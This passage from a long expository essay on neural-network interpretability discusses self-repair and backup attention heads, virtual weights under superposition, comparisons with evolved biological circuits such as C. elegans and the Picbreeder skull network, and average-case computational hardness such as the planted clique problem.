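B is harder to find than A. A is active on French texts, which suggests that it has something to do with French. B is always zero in the intact network, and on a French text it stays at zero when its input changes slightly. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that any score based only on a part's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone can give a dormant backup the same value as an irrelevant part. Someone who read B's weights would notice the "− 2A" immediately, but a part of a large model has thousands of weights, among which such a term would be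 harder to notice.

### Backup heads

An attention module has several heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own pattern. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified 26 heads involved in the task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads copied the name instead.

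Gong and colleagues measured how well these backups work. The intact model's score for "Mary" was 2.57 higher than its score for "John". Without the three name movers, the margin was still 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head separately.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form about nine quadrillion sets of eleven, too many to search for such a group by trying them all. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of heads and measure how much more important each remaining head becomes. Their method ranked a real backup above another head about 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. But the method has to start from the right set. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage, but the method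 then ranked the backups worse than chance.

Similar behaviour appeared in larger models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found that this self-repair was usually partial and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

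Partial repair does less harm to the removal test than the GPT-2 example suggests. Rushing and Nanda note that a few parts are usually far more important than the rest, so a test that underestimates their importance may still identify them. Some of the repair is also a mechanical result of the model rescaling the residual stream before it computes the final scores. Removing a head often makes the stream's vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. By their rough estimate, this alone offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

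### Backups or counterweights

*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads in GPT-2 small accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed. These heads normally make the predicted name less likely, and they do so less strongly when the name movers are gone. This mechanism differs from what the word "backup" suggests, which is a part that stays inactive until another fails.

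Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works like this. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). A later part's contribution to the verdict approximately followed a straight line:

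E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. The part normally contributes −0.5, so it counts against the verdict. When λ falls to 0, the part contributes +0.5 and appears to compensate for a failure, although it is still following the same rule. If a part switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well. The researchers picked these parts because they affect words like "true" and "false", so the proportions may be different for other parts.

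This is fairly encouraging for interpretability, since researchers can study a counterweight in the intact model. The perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof may be rare, as even GPT-2's backup heads contributed 0.57 before researchers removed any components.

Models also make corrections when nobody interferes with them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added. The effect developed during training and grew stronger when the researchers amplified the earlier layer's output. So even if we correctly label what a neuron adds, we can't tell from the label whether the next layer will cancel it.

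### How much the parts overlap

Self-repair may become less effective as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed enough heads from models of different sizes to take away 0.5 of direct support for the right name. A model with 410 million parameters recovered all of the loss, but one with 12 billion was left with a loss of about 0.38, mainly because its counterweights were weaker to begin with. On this task, removing parts therefore gives a more accurate picture of the larger model than of the smaller one.

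However, some of the larger model's response was hidden. In a related test, the net response of its other attention heads was only 0.07, but when the researchers stopped the most helpful heads from responding, the damage grew by 0.30. It took 34 heads to account for most of the positive response, compared with one in a model with a billion parameters. All these models are small by current standards, and the test again used the task about Mary and John.

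The amount of overlap also varies between models of similar size. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that process images and text, in cases where the image contradicts what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these, removing any single head would not have been enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed entire circuits from four models and searched for replacements, but found no strong compact ones. The search could have missed a replacement spread thinly over many parts.

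Overlap also lets two researchers draw different but correct circuit diagrams of the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) suggests checking a diagram for missing alternatives by removing a part from the isolated circuit and, separately, from the whole model. If the removal does more damage in the isolated circuit, the rest of the model probably contains a substitute.

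### Why training might produce redundancy

Dropout may be one reason networks spread computation over many parts, since a feature carried by a single neuron disappears whenever training switches that neuron off. In small networks, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half, perhaps because each feature took up several neurons. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would make backups useful during training, but they did not test this.

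The residual stream may help too. If one layer adds nothing, later layers still receive everything the other earlier layers added. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains. On this view, if one head fails to copy "Mary", a later head can correct the error. However, they note that other parts of the model don't seem to make up for the loss of heads that do some basic tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

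The loss may also favour redundancy directly. With only two possible tokens, if the right one leads by a margin m, the loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

One part that adds 2 to the margin lowers the loss to 0.127. A second part that adds another 2 lowers it to 0.018. Gradient descent can therefore strengthen the second part even if the first never fails. If you then remove either part, the model still gives the right token a probability of 88%. Limited space and weight decay work against such duplication, and it isn't known how much each of these causes contributes in current models.

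### Connections that only interfere

Superposition adds a different problem, which is that two parts can have a strong connection just because their directions in the residual stream overlap. If one part writes the vector v and another reads with the vector k, the inner product v · k is the virtual weight between them. It measures the first part's direct effect on the second, although the model does not store this number.

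Turner and colleagues calculated these weights for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the block using a large dictionary of more interpretable features, and tracked the remaining error. They then wrote out the virtual weights, about 331 million in total, between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that act through attention.

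The model has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to an output token. These connections all come from roughly 2.1 million parameters, because each token has 256 numbers for input and 256 for output. Training therefore can't set every connection separately, and strengthening a useful one may also strengthen useless ones.

For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The main paths through the model aren't much easier to interpret. The direct path, which combines the token with its position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

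To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues measured each one's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that acts on the score of one token, this is approximately

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the part that the weight comes from and p is the probability of the token it affects. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 200 times as much. This is why "utions" hardly matters despite its large weight. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place.

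They also measured helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when a weight is absent. The weight towards "utions" has negative helpfulness because it can only make the predictions slightly worse. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Deleting the least effective 70% of the network's virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1% on a typical prediction. Deleting 85% raised the loss by about 0.07, lowering that probability by about 7%. These figures are averages over ordinary text, so a weight that matters only in very rare cases could be among the first deleted.

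### The length of a complete description

Deleting 85% of the virtual weights leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting them to roughly the original parameter count badly damaged the model. In a random sample of the virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Even counting only the statistically clear cases, a model with 2.9 million parameters has tens of millions of helpful virtual weights. The test for helpfulness removes one weight at a time, so it can also underrate weights that duplicate each other.

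The original parameters already describe the model completely. Rewriting them in terms of more legible parts made the description much longer, because the new description lists separately all the connections that the model packs into the same few dimensions. A partial description can be much shorter than this full list. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, though removing many weights at once could have effects that this estimate misses.

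A better choice of parts might shorten the description further. The modular-addition network looked complicated until researchers described it in terms of rotations, and Turner and colleagues suspect that their model would also look simpler in other terms. They acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features are still polysemantic. So their result doesn't show that every legible description must be long.

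Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and each pair has at least one virtual weight, not counting connections through attention. Most of these weights may do nothing, but Turner and colleagues say that their methods for checking this do not scale well to frontier models.

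## Evolved biological systems as a comparison

Living things, like trained neural networks, work even though nobody designed them to be understood. Natural selection keeps variants that survive and reproduce, much as gradient descent keeps changes that lower the loss, and neither process depends on whether a person can understand the result. Biologists have studied evolved systems for centuries and still can't explain most of them in detail, and trained networks may prove just as hard to explain.

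Every step of this argument is open to question. Natural selection and gradient descent may differ in ways that affect how easy their products are to understand. Living things may be hard to understand because experiments on them are difficult, rather than because evolution makes tangled mechanisms. And biologists have explained some evolved mechanisms very well.

### The worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) uses an updated map with 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 890 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections. The paper describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, its neural activity and its behaviour as still unresolved.

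Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts neural responses. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded which other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head, and found a reliable connection in 1,310. They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but over all pairs the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

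One reason is that the diagram is incomplete. Neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they aren't connected to. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling, the measurements agreed somewhat better with the diagram. The diagram also doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. One of the worm's neurons has the machinery to inhibit a neighbour with glutamate, but excites it by releasing a peptide. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) does reproduce the worm's apparently random switching between crawling forwards and backwards, but it uses physiological measurements as well as anatomy.

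This makes the worm weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears. A network's weights leave nothing out, and anyone who has them can compute every activation by running the network. Worm researchers don't have such complete information. A language model's opacity is the difficulty of understanding it that remains even with this information.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) warn about models that merely behave correctly. They describe a simulation that joins the worm's wiring to the body of a fly, with an artificial network trained to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walks very much like a real one, but we learn nothing about either animal from it. Interpretability researchers face a similar risk when they train a second network to imitate part of a model, because the second network could produce the right outputs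 through a different computation.

### One rhythm from many mechanisms

A small circuit in crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the synapse strengths and neuron properties. Very different settings gave almost the same rhythm. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings from real animals confirmed that different underlying structures can produce the same rhythm.

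Biologists use the term degeneracy for any case where structurally different parts can do the same job. A 2001 review by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally found examples at every level, which *Multistability and metastability* describes as running from the genetic code to social communication. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy in the engineer's sense: a boat with two identical engines is redundant, while a boat with sails and oars is degenerate. *Degeneracy* points out that such parts are interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others. Someone who tested the boat only on windy days might conclude that the oars did nothing, even though they could move the boat when the wind dropped.

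Degeneracy causes a problem for biologists, who usually have to combine measurements from many animals. Suppose a circuit works only when two of its settings multiply to 12. One animal has settings of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Averaging the two gives 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so the average describes a circuit that doesn't work. Researchers who study a language model can avoid this by working on a single trained model, but their explanation may not apply to a model from another training run.

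Degeneracy doesn't always prevent understanding. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter codons for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so most amino acids have more than one codon. Biologists still worked out the entire code in the 1960s, and it fits in a table on one page.

### Cells that respond to combinations

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, often respond to mixtures of things, such as what an animal sees and which rule it is following. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made this "mixed selectivity" prominent in 2013. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that the useful kind is nonlinear, meaning that the response to a combination isn't the sum of the responses to its parts.

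Suppose a monkey must press the left button for a red cue under rule A and for a blue cue under rule B. Let c be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let r be 0 for rule A and 1 for rule B. The monkey should press left when

c + r − 2cr = 1

A neuron that only adds up weighted inputs can't compute this from c and r alone. It can if another neuron supplies the product cr by responding to red only under rule B. That neuron would look inconsistent to anyone who studied colour or rules separately, but it makes the task easy for the neurons that receive its output.

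If brains mix variables for this reason, networks trained on similar tasks might do so too, and the mixing would be a useful part of the computation. How common it is remains uncertain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only a limited amount of nonlinear mixing in each of two cortical areas that are important for such tasks.

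### An evolved circuit and a designed chip

Evolution can also produce strange mechanisms in electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a small region of a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. He gave the circuit no clock, which engineers normally use to time events. Some cells in the evolved circuit had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them at a fixed value made the circuit work less well. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects that the chip's wiring diagram doesn't show.

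Thompson's circuit could exploit the physical properties of its chip because the algorithm tested every candidate on a real chip. Gradient descent works with a network's equations, and the trained network behaves almost identically on any suitable computer. A neural network may be as strange as Thompson's circuit, but all the strangeness must be in its weights and architecture.

People can have a complete description of a system and still lack the right tools for understanding it. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. As Jonas and Kording (2017) recount in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, he imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. Jonas and Kording tried a version of this on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Another team had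 mapped its 3,510 transistors precisely enough for a simulation to run old video games.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether three games would still start. In 1,565 cases the removal made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games started. The other 385 transistors mattered for some games but not others. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong fails without it.

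Other standard methods did little better. The activity of five transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none had a direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. For one game, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that summarised all the activity in six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Those are real parts of the design, but identifying them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

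Engineers designed this chip, and students learn how it works. If neuroscience's methods can't recover that explanation, their failure on brains is poor evidence that evolution made brains incomprehensible, which is a serious problem for the argument from biology. But the chip result doesn't make networks any easier to understand, since Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip and could run any experiment they liked.

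The test was also harder than it needed to be. The simulated chip only started games, which uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest they would have learned more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers often take a similar approach by comparing two prompts that differ in only one word.

### When evolution produces tidy parts

Evolved systems are not always tangled. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005 that the outcome can depend on whether the goal keeps changing. They evolved logic circuits that had to compute either

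(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

or the same formula with OR in place of AND. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With a fixed goal, the circuits tended to come out tangled. When the goal switched back and forth every few generations, they developed separate modules for the two XORs, which both goals need, so that a small change could turn one solution into the other. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that simply charging a price for each connection also led to modular networks.

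Language-model training has only weak versions of these pressures. The texts vary enormously, and many call for the same skills, but the loss function stays the same throughout. Weight decay penalizes large weights, not the number of connections. It could still encourage some modularity, so these experiments give some reason for hope, but little indication of how modular a language model should be.

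Biologists have also had successes, several of them recent and in the fruit fly. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the wiring of the nerve cord that controls the legs and activated the neurons that bring commands from the brain. They took the neuron that drove rhythmic leg activity most strongly and pruned the simulation to a minimal circuit of three neurons, one inhibitory and two excitatory. A Chinese news article, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* by 许 (2026), describes a 2024 model of the fly's visual system whose predictions for individual neurons matched recordings from real flies.

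The visual model combined the wiring diagram with a guess that the circuit detects motion. Such guesses are useful because wiring alone often fails to determine a circuit's activity when the properties of its neurons are unknown, as *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) notes. Nobody needs such a guess to predict a language model's activations. Knowing what a mechanism is for still helps explain it, but people auditing a model for unknown dispositions don't have that knowledge.

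### Two networks that draw the same skull

The most direct comparison of evolution with gradient descent found the opposite of what you would expect from the biological argument. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks, one evolved and one trained by gradient descent, that draw almost exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. Since the only inputs are positions in the picture, each neuron's activations also form a picture, and a person can look at the whole network at once.

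The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the networks behind the chosen images, sometimes adding new neurons or connections. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that produces the skull image into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then built a second network with the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the image.

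In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A single neuron can introduce it by computing a function such as exp(−x²), which has the same value at x and −x, and later neurons can build on the result. Some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the face don't become symmetric until the final output. Changing any weight only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

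Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network's features might be well organized but not aligned with its neurons. They looked at the activations along other directions and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, while the evolved one still gave meaningful variations.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" suggests that fractured, entangled circuitry may also cause superposition and polysemantic neurons. This seems doubtful as a general explanation. In the toy models of superposition, features share dimensions because there are too few dimensions for all of them, whereas the trained skull network had all the capacity that the evolved network needed. Its disorder seems to be a separate source of incidental opacity that would persist in a larger network.

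Gradient descent may not be the underlying cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which may be a sign of the same problem. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, and the skull image's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull. This fits Kashtan and Alon's finding that an unchanging goal tends to produce tangled circuits.

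The skull network learns only one picture, so it can fit the left and right sides separately and lose nothing. A language model, by contrast, sees so many related examples that a shared mechanism may be more efficient. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got the total wrong for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned a single procedure for adding, but it may instead have learned enough separate ones. The modular-addition transformer shows that gradient descent can find a single method, at least for a small problem with a lot of training.

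Follow-up studies suggest that the disorder depends on choices that developers can change. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse pattern of connections and retrained the other weights by gradient descent. Some symmetric features came back, though the result was fragile. They also started from a densely connected network and cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others. This made the remaining features tidier, while other ways of pruning to the same size did not. The number of layers at which the effect was strongest differed from picture to picture.

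Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. A second network compresses the first network's activations into a few numbers and reconstructs them, and the loss penalizes the first network for whatever the second can't reconstruct. With this penalty, networks trained to draw a butterfly had more symmetric neurons, though not from every random start, and drew the butterfly's body slightly less well. In a separate test, a transformer learned division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, it typically took about 98,000 steps to master problems it hadn't trained on. The best version of the penalty cut this to 8,000. So a more orderly network can also learn faster, but activations that another network can compress are not necessarily understandable to a person.

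Order may have other practical benefits. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, consider the function y = |x|. A carefully built network can use one weight to set the slope on both sides of zero, so training it on positive numbers alone to make the slope slightly steeper changes the negative side to match. In an ordinary trained network, the same training tends to damage the negative side. They found that the orderly networks forgot much less, as long as the new examples were compatible with their structure. If this also holds in large models, developers would have a commercial reason to want orderly networks, even if they don't care about interpreting them.

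### Access, adversaries and genomes

Belrose points out that developers can read and change any part of a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Biologists can't do it with other living systems either. Developers can also make exact copies of a network and undo any change. In the experiments by Randi and colleagues, the worms' responses varied between trials, and each recording lasted at most 40 minutes. The equivalent of a slow, noisy experiment on an animal may take seconds on a model. This is a good reason to expect faster progress than in biology, though the microprocessor study shows that access alone isn't enough to understand a system.

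Organisms also have real adversaries. The parasites that cause sleeping sickness keep changing their surface proteins, so the antibodies their host has already made no longer recognise them. Hosts may have become more complicated in response, since a parasite that could imitate a simple internal signal could use it to control the host's body. Some of biology's obscurity therefore comes from selection against being read, as the moth's camouflage does. Ordinary training of neural networks involves no such selection as long as developers don't use the results of inspection in training.

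In another respect, biology should be easier to understand than a trained network. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. The genome can't specify each synapse separately, so development has to reuse the same instructions. Kumar and colleagues similarly point out that the DNA of a symmetric body mostly describes the two sides only once. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network individually and doesn't have to fit its instructions into something as small as a genome, so it can build the same mechanism twice, separately.

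## Problems that are hard on average though nobody designed them to be

Biology shows that the methods people have tried so far can fail on a system nobody designed. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, addresses the stronger possibility that no efficient method exists. Some problems that researchers believe are hard on typical inputs involve no attempt to hide anything.

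### Worst cases and typical cases

An algorithm is efficient, in the usual technical sense, if its running time on inputs of size n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. These inputs may be extremely rare, and they may differ from one algorithm to another.

To define average-case hardness, you also need a distribution Dₙ, a rule for drawing inputs of size n at random. The problem is hard on average over Dₙ if there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for every efficient algorithm A and all large enough n,

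Pr[A fails on x] ≥ δ

when x comes from Dₙ. For yes-or-no questions, cryptographers want δ to be close to ½, so that no algorithm does much better than a coin toss. The same problem can be hard under one distribution and easy under another, so "hard on average" means nothing until you name the distribution. In particular, the claim that neural networks are hard to read on average is incomplete until someone says which networks, drawn how.

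A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of the pairs. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. No efficient algorithm can decide whether any given graph has a Hamiltonian cycle unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most complexity theorists think P = NP is false.

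Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. A simple program can almost always find a path that visits every vertex once. The program starts at any vertex and keeps stepping to an unvisited neighbour. Even with only ten vertices left, the chance that none of them is a neighbour is 1 in 1,024, so the path nearly always gets close to the end before it gets stuck. If it gets stuck at v, the program picks an edge from v back to some earlier vertex w, adds that edge and removes the one that led onwards from w. The new path covers the same vertices but ends at the one that used to follow w. There are about 500 ways to do this, and each new endpoint has an even chance of being joined to any given unvisited vertex.

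Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, falls between worst-case and average-case analysis. An opponent chooses the worst input they can find, and then you add a little random noise to it. Spielman and Teng used this to explain why the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under linear constraints, works well in practice even though contrived inputs can make it take exponentially many steps. They showed that a little noise makes the expected number of steps polynomial.

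This does not hold in general, because randomness can also create hardness. So we can't assume that the noise in training will remove the contrived hard cases.

### A clique in a random graph

A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. In a graph of a million vertices, a coin toss again decides whether each pair shares an edge. There are about 10¹⁹² ways to choose 40 vertices, and the probability that all 780 pairs in a given choice share edges is 2⁻⁷⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²³⁵. The expected number of cliques with 40 members is therefore around 10⁻⁴³. In general, the largest natural clique in a graph of n vertices has at most about 2 log₂ n members.

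Suppose we now choose 200 vertices at random and add every missing edge between them. This planted clique is far larger than any that chance would produce, so the graph determines which vertices belong to it. An exhaustive search would find them, but finding them quickly is difficult. A typical vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, give or take 500, and a member of the clique has only about 100 more, which is well within normal variation.

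Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, review what the known methods can do. Some of them look like this for a million vertices:

| Method | Clique size it needs | With a million vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | just over 2 log₂ n | about 40 |
| Message passing, in which vertices repeatedly update scores from their neighbours' scores | 0.61√n | about 610 |
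| Largest eigenvalue of the table of edges (detects a clique without locating it) | √n | about 1,000 |
| Picking the vertices with the most neighbours | a multiple of √(n log n) | several thousand |

Between the first row and the others, the information is present but no known fast method extracts it. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) calls this a statistical–computational gap and gives planted clique as the canonical example.

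Slower methods that still count as efficient can find a clique whose size is any fixed fraction of √n, and 200 is a fifth of √n. Suppose you draw four vertices at random and all four happen to be in the clique. Their common neighbours include the other 196 members but only about a sixteenth of the remaining vertices, some 62,500. Message passing on a graph of that size needs a clique of only about 152, so it finds the 196. You would have to try around 6 × 10¹⁴ sets of four, and the whole search would take about n⁴, or 10²⁴, steps. Kunisky and Mao found faster algorithms in September 2026 that reduce the exponent from 4 to about 3.25, which is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ steps before constant factors.

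So the conjectured hardness is about how the running time scales as graphs grow. With the older method, each halving of the clique's size relative to √n multiplies the running time by about n. A clique of size n^0.4 has 251 members in a graph of a million vertices, which is a quarter of √n. In a graph of a trillion vertices it has about 63,000, a sixteenth of √n. The ratio keeps falling as n grows, so the exponent in the running time keeps rising, and no fixed power of n is enough. Exhaustive search takes n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which is more than any polynomial but much less than exponential.

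Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) state the conjecture formally in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*. Under the conjecture, for some clique size n^δ with δ below ½, an algorithm's chance of reporting a planted clique differs by at most ⅓ between graphs that have one and graphs that don't. This applies even to algorithms that take slightly longer than polynomial time. Together with a conjecture about noisy equations, it is enough to build public-key encryption, and they argue that both conjectures have survived decades of study.

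Nobody has proved that the problem is hard on average. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since finding the largest clique would be easy if P equalled NP. The evidence is that many people have failed to find an efficient algorithm, and that several broad classes of algorithm provably can't work.

Planting more cliques could make them easier to detect. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* conjectures that t cliques of size k become detectable when tk² is about n, at least when each clique is much smaller than √n and their combined size is much larger. With a million vertices and cliques of size 200, the threshold is about 25 cliques. Together they add around 250,000 edges, which is comparable to the random variation in the total number of edges. But detecting that a graph has too many edges doesn't reveal where any of the cliques are.

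### Proving that a formula has no solution

Random 3-SAT poses a problem similar to finding a clique, except that the task is to show that something is absent. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight combinations of values for three of the variables. With 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses, the expected number of assignments that satisfy every clause is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, so you could answer "no solution" without looking at the formula and almost always be right.

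A refutation algorithm must prove that most random formulas have no solution, and it must never wrongly report this of a satisfiable formula. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that this is hard. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) gives a version of the conjecture in which, for any constant Δ, however large, no efficient algorithm can certify that every assignment violates at least a fixed share ε of the clauses in most random formulas with n variables and Δn clauses. The known efficient methods need about √n clauses per variable, which is 1,000 for a million variables, although solutions almost always disappear above about 4.26 clauses per variable.

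Feige's conjecture seems to be a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes consequences of it that nobody has derived from P ≠ NP alone. Part of the support for the conjecture comes from *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013), which proves it for algorithms that use only averages over the clauses (statistical algorithms). This class excludes some powerful methods, such as the elimination of variables from equations taught in school. That method easily solves the version of the problem in which each clause specifies exactly whether the sum of three variables is odd or even, although statistical algorithms fail on that version too.

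Changing the distribution can matter just as much. Chan and Xu studied a quantum version in which each constraint forbids a random direction in an eight-dimensional space instead of one of eight fixed combinations. They found an efficient algorithm that refutes it with a constant number of constraints per variable, though people might reasonably have expected it to be as hard as the classical problem. According to *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026), an important family of known methods for classical formulas had also relied on an assumption about the distribution, namely that each variable in a clause is negated or not with equal probability.

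### The rare case with a proof

Nobody knows how to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness for planted clique or random 3-SAT. Miklós Ajtai showed how to do it for lattice problems in 1996. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, like a skewed grid, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding a nonzero lattice vector that is nearly as short as possible appears to be very hard.

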